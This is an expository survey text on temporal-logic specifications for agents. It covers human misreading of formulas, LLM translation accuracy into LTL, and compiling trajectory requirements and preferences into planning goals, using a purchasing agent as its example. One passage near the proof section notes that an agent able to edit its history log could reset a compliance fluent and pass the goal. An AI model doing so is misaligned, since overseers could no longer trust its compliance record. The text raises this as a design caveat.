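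A person who approves a specification for an agent needs to know whether every run that the specification allows is acceptable, which is harder to judge than whether one trace satisfies it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can make this judgement, using signal temporal logic and a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each of 62 participants saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

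Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give about 33%. Participants tended to call specifications valid, so they did well on the valid ones and were wrong more often than right on those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Showing the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees made no detectable difference to accuracy, although people preferred the text. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

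The 45% is evidence against assuming that a formula is safe once a person has read it and agreed. It is not an estimate of how well an experienced engineer would do, because the task was new to everyone and nobody had software to search for losing plans. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications are interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

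### Translation by language models

Language models can translate a sentence into a formula. The loosest measure of their success is whether the output is a well-formed formula, and the strictest is whether it is logically equivalent to a reference formula that expresses the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which describes a translation system that repairs malformed output, reports that 93.7% of the system's formulas were well-formed but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. The general models in the comparison, which date from 2024, scored lower on equivalence. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o reached 14.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.4%.

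The same tests also included automatic checks that some trace satisfies the formula and that the formula is not trivial. Every check was passed by 86.2% of all outputs, so more than half of the outputs were wrong despite being well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial. The three readings of the approval rule show why these checks miss so many errors, since all three formulas would pass.

Other results are much better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that recent models, with a few examples in the prompt and no special training, scored close to perfect on most of its requirements, but some errors persisted. On one requirement, models often reversed the if-then. For the approval rule, that would turn H(*p* → O *a*) into H(O *a* → *p*), which requires a payment at every step from the first approval onwards and is false even of *a-p-r*.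 Another requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen. The models' formulas often covered only the speaker or only the listeners.

These two sets of figures come from different sentences and models, so they do not give a single accuracy rate for the task. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that translation succeeded less often as the target formula grew longer, its operators nested more deeply and its smallest automaton gained states. The length of the English sentence was a less consistent predictor. A short instruction with a complicated meaning, such as "a fresh approval for every payment", can therefore be harder to translate than a long and regular one.

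### Catching a wrong translation

One common safeguard is to have a model translate the same sentence several times and take a vote. A program groups logically equivalent formulas by comparing their automata, then keeps the largest group. Voting removes occasional slips such as a misplaced bracket, but not a misreading that most of the samples share. When the samples split, say between one approval that covers all later payments and a separate approval for each payment, the split is more useful than the winning formula because it shows that the sentence is ambiguous and someone should ask the user.

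The user can also check the translation piece by piece. The program shows which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the sentence, for example "every payment" with G(*p* → …) and "report" with F *r*, and the user corrects any part that is wrong. nl2spec, which *LTLGuard* (2026) uses for comparison, has an interactive setting for correcting translations. Checking parts separately works less well when the mistake is in how they fit together. For example, ¬*p* U *a* and ¬*p* W *a* use the same propositions for payment and approval and differ only in the operator that connects them.

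People judge single traces more reliably than formulas, so a program can ask them about traces on which the candidate formulas disagree. For the approval rule, two questions are enough to choose among the three readings: "Is it all right if nobody approves anything and nothing is bought?" and "Is it all right to pay twice on one approval?" In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a teacher labels traces and answers similar plain-language questions, and the program uses the answers to narrow down the LTLf formula. The program identified every target formula in the benchmark with few questions. The method depends on correct answers. It can also find only formulas that its propositions can express, so it would not solve the problem of *a-a-p-p* without propositions for separate orders.

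A fourth approach compares the formula with a plan. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin built such a system for farm robots, using models from 2025. Two separate instances of Claude Sonnet 4 read the farmer's request, and one writes a plan while the other writes an LTL formula. Another program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they match the request. If they don't, the instance that wrote the formula writes a new one. SPIN then checks the plan against the accepted formula. SPIN is a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and either establishes that no run violates a formula or returns a run that does. If the plan violates the formula, it goes back for revision.

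Zuzuárregui and Carpin tried 14 missions five times each. They counted an attempt as successful if all three models agreed, SPIN verified the plan and the result was what the user intended. Of the 70 attempts, 63 succeeded. Missions with explicit numbers succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts and the farmers' own requests in all 20, but missions with vaguer wording, such as "low" for "less than 30°C", succeeded in only 19 of 25. One request, to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", could mean two readings of each tree, one reading of each, or two readings taken between them. GPT-5 rejected the sample runs, and the formula-writing model then corrected its interpretation.

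Agreement between a plan and a formula is weaker evidence that either is correct when both come from the same sentence, because both can miss what the sentence leaves out. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seed in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had the dimensions, but a plan for that row would still have taken the robot out of the field. Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems also need constraints that apply to every mission.

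Their system also shows how the choice of language can settle an ambiguity without anyone noticing. It accepts only co-safe LTL, a fragment that has no "always" operator and whose formulas, when true, can always be shown to be true by a finite run. Of the three readings of the approval rule, only mandatory approval can be written in this fragment.

### From written manuals to checks

Organisations usually give agents manuals rather than single-sentence instructions, and rules in one chapter can depend on definitions in another. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns such manuals into tests for language-model agents that call software tools. Its running example, which is close to the purchasing agent, is a hardware-procurement manual with a rule that an employee must not order an item that is in stock.

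The method works in four steps:

1. A program splits the manual into passages, a language model marks which passages refer to one another, and the program picks a group of related passages.
2. The model writes a concrete scenario for that group, such as a request for a particular monitor that is in stock, and a set of checks on the agent's tool calls. A check can require a call, forbid one or fix the order of two.
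3. Separately, the model writes a "world model" of the same passages, which records what must be true before each tool call and what changes after it.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical constraints true, looks for runs on which the checks and the world model disagree.

The solver searches for runs on which the checks and the world model disagree. A run that passes the checks but breaks a precondition in the world model suggests that the checks are too weak or the world model too strict. A run that the world model allows but a single check rejects suggests that the check is too strict or the world model too weak. A language model then judges which to repair, and cases that stay unresolved after a fixed number of rounds go to a person.

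This cross-checking is useful partly because ordering rules are easy to get wrong. Anand and colleagues encode the rule that an inventory check must come before a warehouse picker is assigned as "there is an inventory check with a picker assignment after it". The same pattern for the purchasing agent is F(*a* ∧ X F *p*). This formula is true of *p-a-p*, in which the first payment has no approval, so in that respect it is weaker than all three readings above. If the world model has approval as a precondition of payment, the solver can find *p-a-p* as a sequence that the formula allows but the model forbids.

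The scenarios also make the checks easier to review. A reviewer only has to decide what the agent should do in a specific case, such as when this monitor is in stock, rather than what a general rule means for every possible run.

Using GPT-5.4, Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases from six manuals of up to 16,644 words, and 285 (about 41%) survived. For an airline's customer-service policy, 57 of 80 survived, but for the longest manual, on cabin safety, only 43 of 164 did. The team read every case that passed the automatic validation and removed 12, some because a check required an exact piece of text. They found no case in which the model had made the same error in the checks and the world model, but they did not review the cases the solver left in conflict. The solver covered only runs of up to 16 tool calls, so it would miss disagreements that appear only in longer ones.

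They then ran six language models on the 285 cases, five times each, and none reached very high compliance. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because the agent never made a required call or never made the call an ordering check refers to. Some of these failures depend on how the checks interpret order. These ordering checks fail if neither call occurs, whereas a formula like ¬*p* W *a* would be true of the same run.

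## Turning a trajectory requirement into a final-state goal

Most fast planners use heuristic search. They estimate how many actions separate each state from the goal and explore the states with the lowest estimates first. These estimates compare a state with a final-state goal, so they do not apply directly to a formula about the whole trajectory. Bacchus and Kabanza's planner TLPlan worked on the formula, building plans step by step and discarding every partial plan that had already broken it. As Baier and McIlraith observe in *Planning with Temporally Extended Goals using Heuristic Search* (2006), this works well for a rule such as "the door must always be open", which many partial plans break early. It is less effective for "the robot must eventually be at home". No partial plan breaks that requirement, so the planner has nothing to discard and no indication of which action brings the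 robot closer.

A final-state goal cannot distinguish *a-p-r* from *p-a-r* because the last state does not record the order of events. Compilation adds fluents that record this order and restates the goal in terms of them, so an ordinary planner can handle the trajectory requirement. If compilation also added actions, a program removes them from the finished plan.

### Three extra fluents for the purchasing agent

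The purchasing agent's state already has the fluents *approved*, *paid* and *reported*. Three more are enough to check both of its rules:

- *once_approved* means that an approval has occurred during the run. It starts false.
- *ok* means that no payment so far has come before the first approval. It starts true.
- *unreported* means that there has been a payment with no report since. It starts false.

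At each step the new values depend only on the event at that step and on the old values:

- *once_approved* becomes *once_approved* ∨ *a*
- *ok* becomes *ok* ∧ (¬*p* ∨ *a* ∨ *once_approved*)
- *unreported* becomes ¬*r* ∧ (*p* ∨ *unreported*)

These are the pure-past forms of the two rules, evaluated one step at a time. The fluent *ok* stores the value of H(*p* → O *a*), and *unreported* is the bit *u* from the section on the temporal languages.

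Because each action of this agent is a single event, the rules reduce to a few effects. Approve makes *once_approved* true. Pay makes *unreported* true and, if *once_approved* is false, makes *ok* false. Report makes *unreported* false. An effect with an "if" is called a conditional effect, which many planners support. The new goal is *paid* ∧ *ok* ∧ ¬*unreported*, which a planner can test on the last state alone. The goal includes *paid* because a run with no events satisfies the other two parts.

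| Run | Event | *paid* | *once_approved* | *ok* | *unreported* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | start | false | false | true | false |
| *a-p-r* | *a* | false | true | true | false |
| *a-p-r* | *p* | true | true | true | true |
| *a-p-r* | *r* | true | true | true | false |
| *p-a-r* | *p* | true | false | false | true |
| *p-a-r* | *a* | true | true | false | true |
| *p-a-r* | *r* | true | true | false | false |

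The two runs now end in different states. Both end with *paid* true and *unreported* false, but *ok* is false at the end of *p-a-r*, so that run doesn't reach the goal. Only *a-p-r* reaches the goal out of the six orders of the three events. The order *a-r-p*, for instance, ends with *unreported* true.

Pay still has no precondition, so a run with an unapproved payment remains possible in the model but fails the final test. A planner can abandon such a run early, because no action makes *ok* true again. An author who wants to discourage violations rather than forbid them can add a penalty for ending with *ok* false.

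In this small office *once_approved* always has the same value as *approved*, so an author could leave it out. If a manager could withdraw an approval, *approved* would become false again but *once_approved* would stay true, which matches the standing approval in ¬*p* W *a*.

### The same memory as an automaton

The added fluents encode a finite automaton with four states. Its start state is Unapproved, and its accepting states are Unapproved and Approved.

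| Current state | *a* | *p* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved | Approved | Violation | Unapproved |
| Approved | Approved | Owing | Approved |
| Owing | Owing | Owing | Approved |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The run *a-p-r* goes through Approved and Owing and back to Approved, while *p-a-r* enters Violation at its first step and stays there. Three fluents have eight combinations of values. The four with *ok* false all correspond to Violation, and three of the others correspond to Unapproved, Approved and Owing. The eighth, with *ok* and *unreported* true and *once_approved* false, never occurs, because a payment before any approval makes *ok* false.

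A planner working on the compiled problem searches through pairs of a world state and an automaton state. Automata theorists call the set of these pairs the product of the two systems. A pair meets the goal when *paid* is true in the world state and the automaton state indicates that both rules are satisfied.

A person can find the fluents for two short rules by hand, but a program has to derive them for arbitrary formulas. Of the three methods below, one starts from an automaton, one from the parts of the formula, and one from a pure-past version of the formula.

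### One fluent per automaton state

Baier and McIlraith start from a nondeterministic automaton. For a given state and symbol, it may have several possible next states or none, whereas the automata described so far have exactly one. It accepts a sequence if at least one way of reading the sequence ends in an accepting state. A nondeterministic automaton can need far fewer states than a deterministic one. Take the artificial requirement that a payment occurred exactly ten steps before the end of the run. A nondeterministic automaton needs 12 states, with one that waits and can start a countdown at any payment and 11 for the countdown. A deterministic automaton must track which of the last 11 steps were payments, which takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

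The method goes as follows:

1. A program turns the LTLf formula into a nondeterministic automaton. It uses the equivalence φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ)) to separate what has to be true now from what has to be true from the next step on. It then simplifies the automaton.
2. For each automaton state *q* the program adds a fluent *E*_q. This fluent is true if at least one way of reading the run so far ends in *q*.
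3. Every action receives conditional effects that update these fluents. *E*_q becomes true if the fluent of some preceding automaton state is true and the action leads to a world state that meets the condition on the transition from that state to *q*. If no transition leads to *q*, including one from *q* to itself, *E*_q becomes false.
4. The fluents that are true at the start are those for the automaton states that can follow a reading of the initial world state.
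5. The new goal is that *E*_q is true for at least one accepting state *q*.

Several of these fluents can be true at once. In the countdown example, three recent payments would make the fluents for three countdown states true. A single sequence of planning states therefore covers every way of reading the run, so the planner never has to choose between transitions.

In the third step, the compiler works out, for each action, what must be true beforehand for a transition condition to be true afterwards. This is necessary because a planner evaluates the conditions of conditional effects in the state before the action, while transition conditions concern the state after it. If the condition is *paid* ∧ *approved* and the action is pay, only *approved* must be true beforehand. Baier and McIlraith prove that, without simplification, the resulting expression for a conjunction of many facts grows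 exponentially with the number of facts.

The automaton can also be exponentially larger than the formula. Suppose the office needs ten different items, in any order. The formula F *i*₁ ∧ F *i*₂ ∧ … ∧ F *i*₁₀ has an automaton with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each set of items bought so far. Baier and McIlraith avoid this by building a separate automaton for each part and requiring all of them to accept at the end. In this example, that gives ten automata with two states each, which need only 20 fluents. The hand-made encoding above also stays small because it tracks the approval rule and the reporting rule separately.

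To test the method, they compiled 16 problems in which a robot moves objects between rooms, and gave them to FF, a heuristic-search planner. The automata had 2 to 37 states, roughly in proportion to the size of the formulas or smaller. FF solved 13 of the problems, each in half a second or less. TLPlan solved 10 and ran out of memory on the rest. On the last problem that both solved, FF took 0.07 seconds and TLPlan took 17.52, or 0.40 with hand-written advice about the domain, but FF's plan had 32 actions to TLPlan's 14. Compilation made it much easier to find a plan that met the requirement, but did not make the plan short. FF's three failures came from its own preprocessing, which tends to blow up when conditional effects contain large formulas.

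### Obligations and synchronising actions

Nine years later, Jorge Torres and Baier used alternating automata to keep the compiled problem small for every formula, in *Polynomial-Time Reformulations of LTL Temporally Extended Goals into Final-State Goals*. An alternating automaton has one state for each part of the formula, so its size is proportional to the formula's. A transition can lead to a choice between states, as in a nondeterministic automaton, or to several states that must all succeed. The automaton's current states can be read as a list of obligations that the rest of the run has to meet.

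The compiled problem has a fluent for each obligation and extra actions that update the list. Camacho, Triantafillou and colleagues, in *Non-Deterministic Planning with Temporally Extended Goals*, give a detailed account of the mechanism in the course of adapting it:

1. After each ordinary action, the planner has to perform an action called copy, which marks all current obligations as waiting.
2. The planner then performs a synchronising action for each waiting obligation. "α and β" turns into the two obligations α and β. "α or β" turns into whichever one the planner picks. "Always α" turns into α, due now, and "always α" again from the next step. For "eventually α" the planner picks between α now and "eventually α" again from the next step. A single proposition disappears if it is true in the current state, and otherwise the planner is stuck and has to try a different choice.
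3. When no obligation is waiting, an action called world allows the next ordinary action.

The run succeeds if every obligation left at the end is allowed to remain open. "Always α" may remain open because the run has kept it to the end, but "eventually α" may not.

Suppose the agent has just paid, and the reporting rule takes the form G(¬*p* ∨ F *r*) in this method. The planner copies the obligations, expands the "always", picks F *r* from the "or" because ¬*p* is false, postpones F *r* to the next step, and returns to ordinary actions. Including the payment, this adds six actions to the plan. If the run stops there, F *r* is still on the list of obligations, so the goal fails.

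### Storing the previous step

Both of these methods work on formulas about the future, which leave open what the rest of the run has to look like. For a pure-past formula that question does not come up. Bonassi and colleagues, whose use of the equivalence for "since" appears above, built a compiler called Plan4Past on this difference. It works as follows:

1. For every part of the formula of the form Y φ, the compiler adds a fluent that stores the value of φ at the previous step. For every part φ S ψ, it adds a fluent that stores the value of φ S ψ itself at the previous step. All of these start false.
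2. For each part of the formula, the compiler adds an axiom, a rule by which the planner works out a value from the current state. The axiom for φ S ψ makes it true if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and the stored value is true.
3. Every action receives the same additional effects, which copy the values just worked out into the stored fluents.
4. The new goal is that the value of the whole formula is true in the last state.

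For the purchasing agent's two rules, the compiler adds three stored fluents. The one for O *a* corresponds to the hand-made *once_approved*, the one for O(*p* ∧ ¬O *a*) to the opposite of *ok*, and the one for (¬*r*) S (*p* ∧ ¬*r*) to *unreported*. The stored values are one step behind the hand-made ones. Just after the payment in *a-p-r*, the stored value for the outstanding payment is still false, but the axiom gives true because *p* is true at the current step. When the agent files its report, the report's additional effects store that true value, and the axiom now gives false because *r* is true.

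Because of this delay, the update is the same for every action. Each action only stores values that the planner has already computed for the state it is leaving, so the compiler does not have to work out how each action affects each condition. Plan4Past formulas are about fluents, so to include events, an author can represent *p* by a fluent that the pay action makes true and every other action makes false.

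The number of stored fluents grows at most linearly with the length of the formula, and the plan needs no extra actions. A requirement that a payment occur exactly ten steps before the end becomes the pure-past formula *p* with ten "yesterdays" in front, and ten stored fluents are enough to track it. Those fluents can take on all the combinations of values that make the deterministic automaton so large, but the compiler never has to list those combinations.

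### Size, plan length and benchmark results

In theory, the temporal requirement does not make classical planning any harder. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for ordinary final-state goals, LTLf goals and pure-past goals. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and is at least as hard as any other problem that can. In practice, the three methods differ in the size of the compiler's output and in how hard the planner then has to search.

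Bonassi and colleagues compared all three on 152 problems from four planning domains: stacking blocks, sending out rovers to collect and transmit data, scheduling a production line, and running a lift. They used LAMA, a heuristic search planner, throughout, with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem. 32 of the problems used goals from Torres and Baier's own tests. The other 120 had new and harder goals, with plans of up to 652 actions.

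| Method | Added fluents | Added actions | Solved, earlier goals (32) | Solved, new goals (120) | Solved, total (152) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baier and McIlraith | one per automaton state, exponential at worst | none | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Torres and Baier | proportional to the LTLf formula | several after each ordinary action | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Bonassi and colleagues | at most proportional to the pure-past formula | none | 32 | 90 | 122 |

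The synchronising actions account for the collapse of the second method, Torres and Baier's encoding, on the new goals. Even on the earlier goals, on average 94.3% of the actions in its plans were bookkeeping. An average plan had about 8 ordinary actions out of 133 in the blocks domain, and about 22 out of 349 on the production line. The planner has to search through these longer sequences. On the earlier production-line problems, LAMA examined 3,863 states on average with this encoding and about 53 with either of the others. Excluding bookkeeping actions, all three methods gave plans of similar length.

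LAMA searched the problems compiled by Baier and McIlraith's method about as efficiently as those compiled by Plan4Past, but Baier and McIlraith's compiler often did not finish. It compiled only 7 of the 21 new blocks problems. Plan4Past compiled 94.7% of all the problems within ten seconds. But the two methods tied at 29 out of 29 on the lift problems, and on the production line Baier and McIlraith's method took 739 seconds to solve a problem on which Plan4Past ran out of time.

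The comparison favours pure-past formulas in two ways. Bonassi and colleagues wrote the new goals in pure-past form first, then produced equivalent LTLf versions for the other two methods. They also left out one family of Torres and Baier's goals, formulas with many nested "until" operators, because they found no easy pure-past translation. Those are the cases where the difficulty of translating between the languages would matter. The result supports Plan4Past for requirements that are easy to write in terms of the past, including both of the purchasing agent's rules, but doesn't show how it would do on other requirements.

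An earlier comparison supports the finding about synchronising actions. Camacho, Baier and colleagues adapted the two older methods to actions with uncertain outcomes and tested both on the same problems. The alternating encodings took almost no time to produce, but they sometimes contained ten times as many new fluents as the automaton-based ones, and the planner was almost always slower on them. Their worst-case guarantee was of limited use in these tests because the automata, which can be exponentially large, were small for most of the formulas people wrote.

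### When outcomes are uncertain

So far every action has had a known effect. Suppose instead that the bank either clears a payment or bounces it, and the agent finds out only afterwards. The solution is then a policy, which gives an action for each situation that can arise and must meet the requirement whatever the bank does. Planning researchers call this fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning. "Fully observable" means the agent sees each outcome after it occurs.

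Imagine that the agent has one attempt at a payment, and the office requires either that the payment clears and a report follows, or that it bounces and a cancellation (*c*) follows:

F(*cleared* ∧ F *r*) ∨ F(*bounced* ∧ F *c*).

The agent can satisfy this formula by paying, looking at the outcome, and then reporting or cancelling. A nondeterministic automaton for the formula can split at the start into one branch for each half. If a planner has to pick a branch before the agent pays, either choice fails for one of the bank's responses, so the planner finds no policy even though one exists.

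The same early choice does no harm when outcomes are certain. A plan then fixes the entire run in advance, so the planner can pick the branch that suits that run. It needs only one plan and one accepting path through the automaton, and it can search for both together. When outcomes are uncertain, the planner chooses the policy before the bank responds, and the right branch depends on that response.

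In *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, De Giacomo and Rubin describe this as a conflict between two kinds of nondeterminism. The automaton's choices are "angelic", since one good choice is enough for acceptance, while the environment's are "devilish", since the policy has to survive all of them. If the agent makes the automaton's choices, it needs to know the future. If the environment makes them, it can keep the automaton from ever reaching its accepting state, even after the agent has satisfied the formula. They therefore convert the nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one before combining it with the planning problem.

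In the worst case, converting an LTLf formula produces a deterministic automaton that is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. De Giacomo and Rubin prove that deciding whether a policy exists also takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Even the smallest successful policy can need a doubly exponential amount of memory. They add that the blow-up often does not occur. For pure-past formulas, which have smaller automata, the worst-case time is singly exponential.

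The three compilation methods fare differently here. In Baier and McIlraith's encoding, fluents for both branches can be true at the same time, so the planner never picks a branch. The set of fluents true at any moment amounts to a state of the deterministic automaton, so the encoding carries over. Camacho and colleagues replace each nondeterministic action with one deterministic action per outcome, compile those, and recombine them into a single nondeterministic action.

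Torres and Baier's encoding does not carry over completely. In the cleared-or-bounced example, the formula is an "or", and the planner has to pick one half during synchronisation, before the agent has paid. Camacho and colleagues therefore describe the alternating encoding as sound but incomplete in the AAAI 2017 version of their work. Every policy it yields is correct, but it can miss policies that exist. They had called it complete in the earlier version. Restoring completeness would have meant giving up the guarantee that the compiled problem stays small.

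De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022) prove that Plan4Past's encoding is also correct, without changes, for actions with uncertain outcomes, since a value that depends only on the past involves no choice.

De Giacomo and Rubin's analysis also shows that the added fluents let a policy choose the right action from the current state alone. The current state is always enough for an ordinary final-state goal, but for a trajectory requirement, the right action can depend on what happened earlier. In the compiled problem, the fluents record the relevant part of the past in the state.

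### Runs that never end

A purchasing service that handles orders for years has no final state to test. Camacho and colleagues gave it a final-state goal by adding an artificial action with an uncertain outcome.

For infinite traces, an automaton accepts if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. The compiler adds an action called *continue*, which the planner may use only when the automaton is in an accepting state. The action has two possible outcomes. One makes a special fluent *goal* true, which ends the run. The other lets the run go on, but the planner must perform at least one other action before using *continue* again. The planner looks for a policy that is certain to reach *goal*, provided that every possible outcome of a repeated action eventually occurs. Since the planner cannot control the outcome of *continue*, its policy must be able to get back to an accepting state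 whenever the run goes on. Removing *continue* from that policy leaves one that visits accepting states infinitely often.

### Many orders at once

PDDL authors generally write a single action schema for many objects, such as pay(*x*), where *x* stands for any order. The planner usually begins by replacing each schema with all its instances, which is called grounding. Lifted planners work with the schemas directly, which helps when there are many objects.

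Grounding multiplies the size of the compiled problem. Suppose an office has 200 orders, each with its own approval, payment and report, and each subject to the two rules. With three actions and three stored fluents per order, there are 600 action instances and 600 stored fluents. Each stored fluent needs two conditional effects, one for true and one for false. Plan4Past adds the same update to every action, so the grounded problem has 600 × 1,200 = 720,000 additional effects. This growth is polynomial, but it still leaves a lot for a planner to read.

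It is easy to write a better version by hand by giving the three extra fluents a variable, as *once_approved*(*x*), *ok*(*x*) and *unreported*(*x*). Then pay(*x*) makes *unreported*(*x*) true and, if *once_approved*(*x*) is false, makes *ok*(*x*) false. It does not change the fluents of other orders. The goal is that *ok*(*x*) is true and *unreported*(*x*) is false for every order *x*. The problem text is the same length for two orders as for 200. This version also accepts the run *a-a-p-p* with one approval and one payment for each order, provided that the reports follow.

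Baier and McIlraith's 2006 method accepts only formulas without variables, although they extended it in companion work to some formulas with variables. In 2025, researchers published lifted compilers for PDDL3-style constraints, which rewrite the action schemas without grounding them first.

### Why the two problems have the same plans

A compilation is useful only if the compiled problem has a plan exactly when the original has one. Showing this for the purchasing agent takes two steps.

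First, the added fluents always have their intended values. Before any event, this is true by the choice of starting values. Suppose it is true after some number of steps and another event occurs. A payment is outstanding after this event exactly if the event is not a report and either the event is a payment or a payment was already outstanding. This is the update rule for *unreported*. The same check works for *once_approved* and *ok*, so by induction the fluents are correct after every step. Bonassi and colleagues prove the general version by applying this reasoning to every part of the formula, from the smallest parts to the whole.

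Second, the same action sequences are possible in both problems, because the compiler has not changed any precondition and the new effects do not change any of the original fluents. By the first step, the compiled goal is true at the end of a sequence exactly when that sequence satisfies the requirement. The two problems therefore have the same plans, so if a planner that never misses a solution finds none for the compiled problem, the original has none either.

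The same argument works for Baier and McIlraith's encoding if the set of automaton states the run can have reached replaces the values of the formula's parts. In Torres and Baier's encoding, compiled plans also contain synchronising actions. Removing these actions gives an original plan, and inserting suitable ones into any original plan gives a compiled plan.

The argument depends on two assumptions that matter a great deal once an agent acts outside a planner's model.

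First, the planner must know the truth of every proposition in the formula at every step. The update for *ok* uses *a* and *p*, and if nobody can tell whether a manager's vague email was an approval, the rule has no definite value to store. This problem arises when the agent cannot observe a proposition. Uncertain outcomes alone do not cause it, because in FOND planning the agent learns each outcome before acting again.

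The second is that actions change the added fluents only through the update rule. This is true by construction in the compiled problem, because the added fluents have new names that none of the original actions mention. If an action could set *ok* back to true, the run *p-a-r* followed by that action would reach the goal, and a planner would have no reason to avoid it. A real purchasing agent's history might be stored in a log file or a spreadsheet, and whether the agent can edit that record depends on its permissions.

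## Preferences as costs and rewards

A planner rejects every plan that breaks a hard requirement. If no plan can meet the requirement, the planner returns nothing, even if the office would rather have an unapproved purchase than no printer paper. A preference is a requirement that a plan may break at a stated cost. The extra fluents from the previous section still track whether a plan keeps the rule, but breaking it now raises the plan's cost instead of making the plan fail the goal. The same idea provides rewards for agents that learn by trial and error.

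### Counting violations in PDDL3

In PDDL3, an author marks a goal or trajectory constraint as a preference and can give it a name. Under Gerevini and Long's definition, breaking a preference never makes a plan invalid and affects only the plan metric, the formula a planner uses to compare valid plans. In the metric, *is-violated* followed by a name gives the number of preferences with that name that the plan breaks, and the author multiplies this count by a weight. Suppose preferences *p1*, *p2* and *p3* have weights 10, 5 and 1. A plan that breaks *p1* and *p3* scores 11 and a plan that breaks *p2* and *p3* scores 6, so the planner should prefer the second plan.

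The number of violations counted depends on how the author writes the preference. In an example by Gerevini and Long, tourists should visit Paris. If one preference covers all the tourists, the count is 1 whether one of them misses Paris or all of them do. If each tourist has a separate preference, the count is the number who miss it. An author can also make an action's precondition a preference, and the count then rises each time the action occurs without that precondition being met. If *approved* is a preferred precondition of *pay*, three unapproved payments count as three violations, whereas a single trajectory preference for the approval rule would count them as one.

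PDDL3 does not measure how badly a plan breaks a preference. If each report is due within two steps, a report that arrives one step late counts the same as one that never arrives.

### Collecting or forgoing a preference

Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that planners need no special machinery for soft goals, which are preferences about the final state. Their compilation turns a soft goal into a hard goal that a plan can reach in two ways. For a soft goal *g* with weight *w*, it works as follows:

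1. The compiler adds a new fluent, here called *settled*, and makes it a hard goal.
2. It adds an action called end, which closes the ordinary part of the plan. After it, no ordinary action is possible.
3. It adds an action called collect, which costs nothing, requires *g* to be true and makes *settled* true.
4. It adds an action called forgo, which costs *w*, requires *g* to be false and also makes *settled* true.

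Every plan must settle each soft goal exactly once, after the ordinary actions have finished. Letting the planner settle the goals in any order would multiply the number of equivalent plans, so Keyder and Geffner fix one order in advance.

They measure a plan by its utility, which is the total weight of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. The compiled plan costs as much as its ordinary actions plus the weights of the soft goals it forgoes. The weights it forgoes equal the total of all the weights minus the weights it achieves. Therefore

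cost of the compiled plan = total of all the weights − utility of the original plan.

The weights add up to the same total for every plan, so the compiled plan with the lowest cost corresponds to the original plan with the highest utility.

For the purchasing agent, the hard goal is *paid* ∧ ¬*unreported*, and the approval rule is a soft goal with weight 10. The fluent *ok* from the previous section turns that rule into a condition on the final state. The actions pay and report cost 1 each. The table gives the total cost of three plans at two different approval costs.

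| Plan | Approval costs 3 | Approval costs 12 |
|---|---|---|
| approve, pay, report, end, collect | 5 | 14 |
| pay, report, end, forgo | 12 | 12 |
| pay, approve, report, end, forgo | 15 | 24 |

When an approval costs 3, the lowest-cost plan gets approval before making the payment. When it costs 12, the lowest-cost plan skips approval and incurs the penalty. The planner switches at 10, the weight of the preference. Getting approval late is never worthwhile, because the plan then incurs both the approval cost and the penalty.

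Keyder and Geffner tested the compilation on problems from the 2008 planning competition. The best specialised planner for soft goals had found optimal plans for 71 of 180 problems, while an ordinary planner that minimises cost found optimal plans for 78 of the compiled versions. Among planners that look for good plans without proving them optimal, the ordinary planner LAMA gave the best plan for 97 of 110 compiled problems, while the most successful specialised planner did so for 34 of the originals.

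### Preferences about the whole trajectory

*Compiling Away Soft Trajectory Constraints in Planning* (Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2018) extended the method to any LTLf formula. The compiler tracks each preference with a deterministic automaton, which ordinary actions update through conditional effects, much as they do for a hard requirement. Every plan must end with an action called penalize, which costs the total weight of the preferences whose automata are not in an accepting state. The goal does not require the automata to accept, so a plan that breaks a preference is still valid. Using a standard method to split penalize into simpler actions with fixed costs gives essentially Keyder and Geffner's end, collect and forgo actions.

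A penalty applied only at the end gives the planner little guidance along the way, because a plan that has broken a preference has the same cost so far as one that has kept it. Wright and colleagues therefore tried a variant that adds the preference's weight to the cost when its automaton leaves its accepting states and subtracts it when the automaton returns. If the reporting rule has weight 4, a payment made when no earlier payment is awaiting a report adds 4, and the report that returns the automaton to an accepting state subtracts 4. The plan's total cost is the same as with the penalty at the end.

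However, the refunds are negative costs, which most planners do not accept. Wright and colleagues tried shifting all the costs upwards to make them non-negative, but this changed which plan was cheapest. In one shifted version, an action that breaks a preference costs twice the weight, each further action before the repair costs the weight, and the repair is free. With a weight of 4, an agent that reports right after paying incurs a cost of 8, and one that first browses the catalogue for two steps incurs a cost of 16, although both obey the rule. If there are no hard goals, the empty plan can become the cheapest because it incurs each penalty only once.

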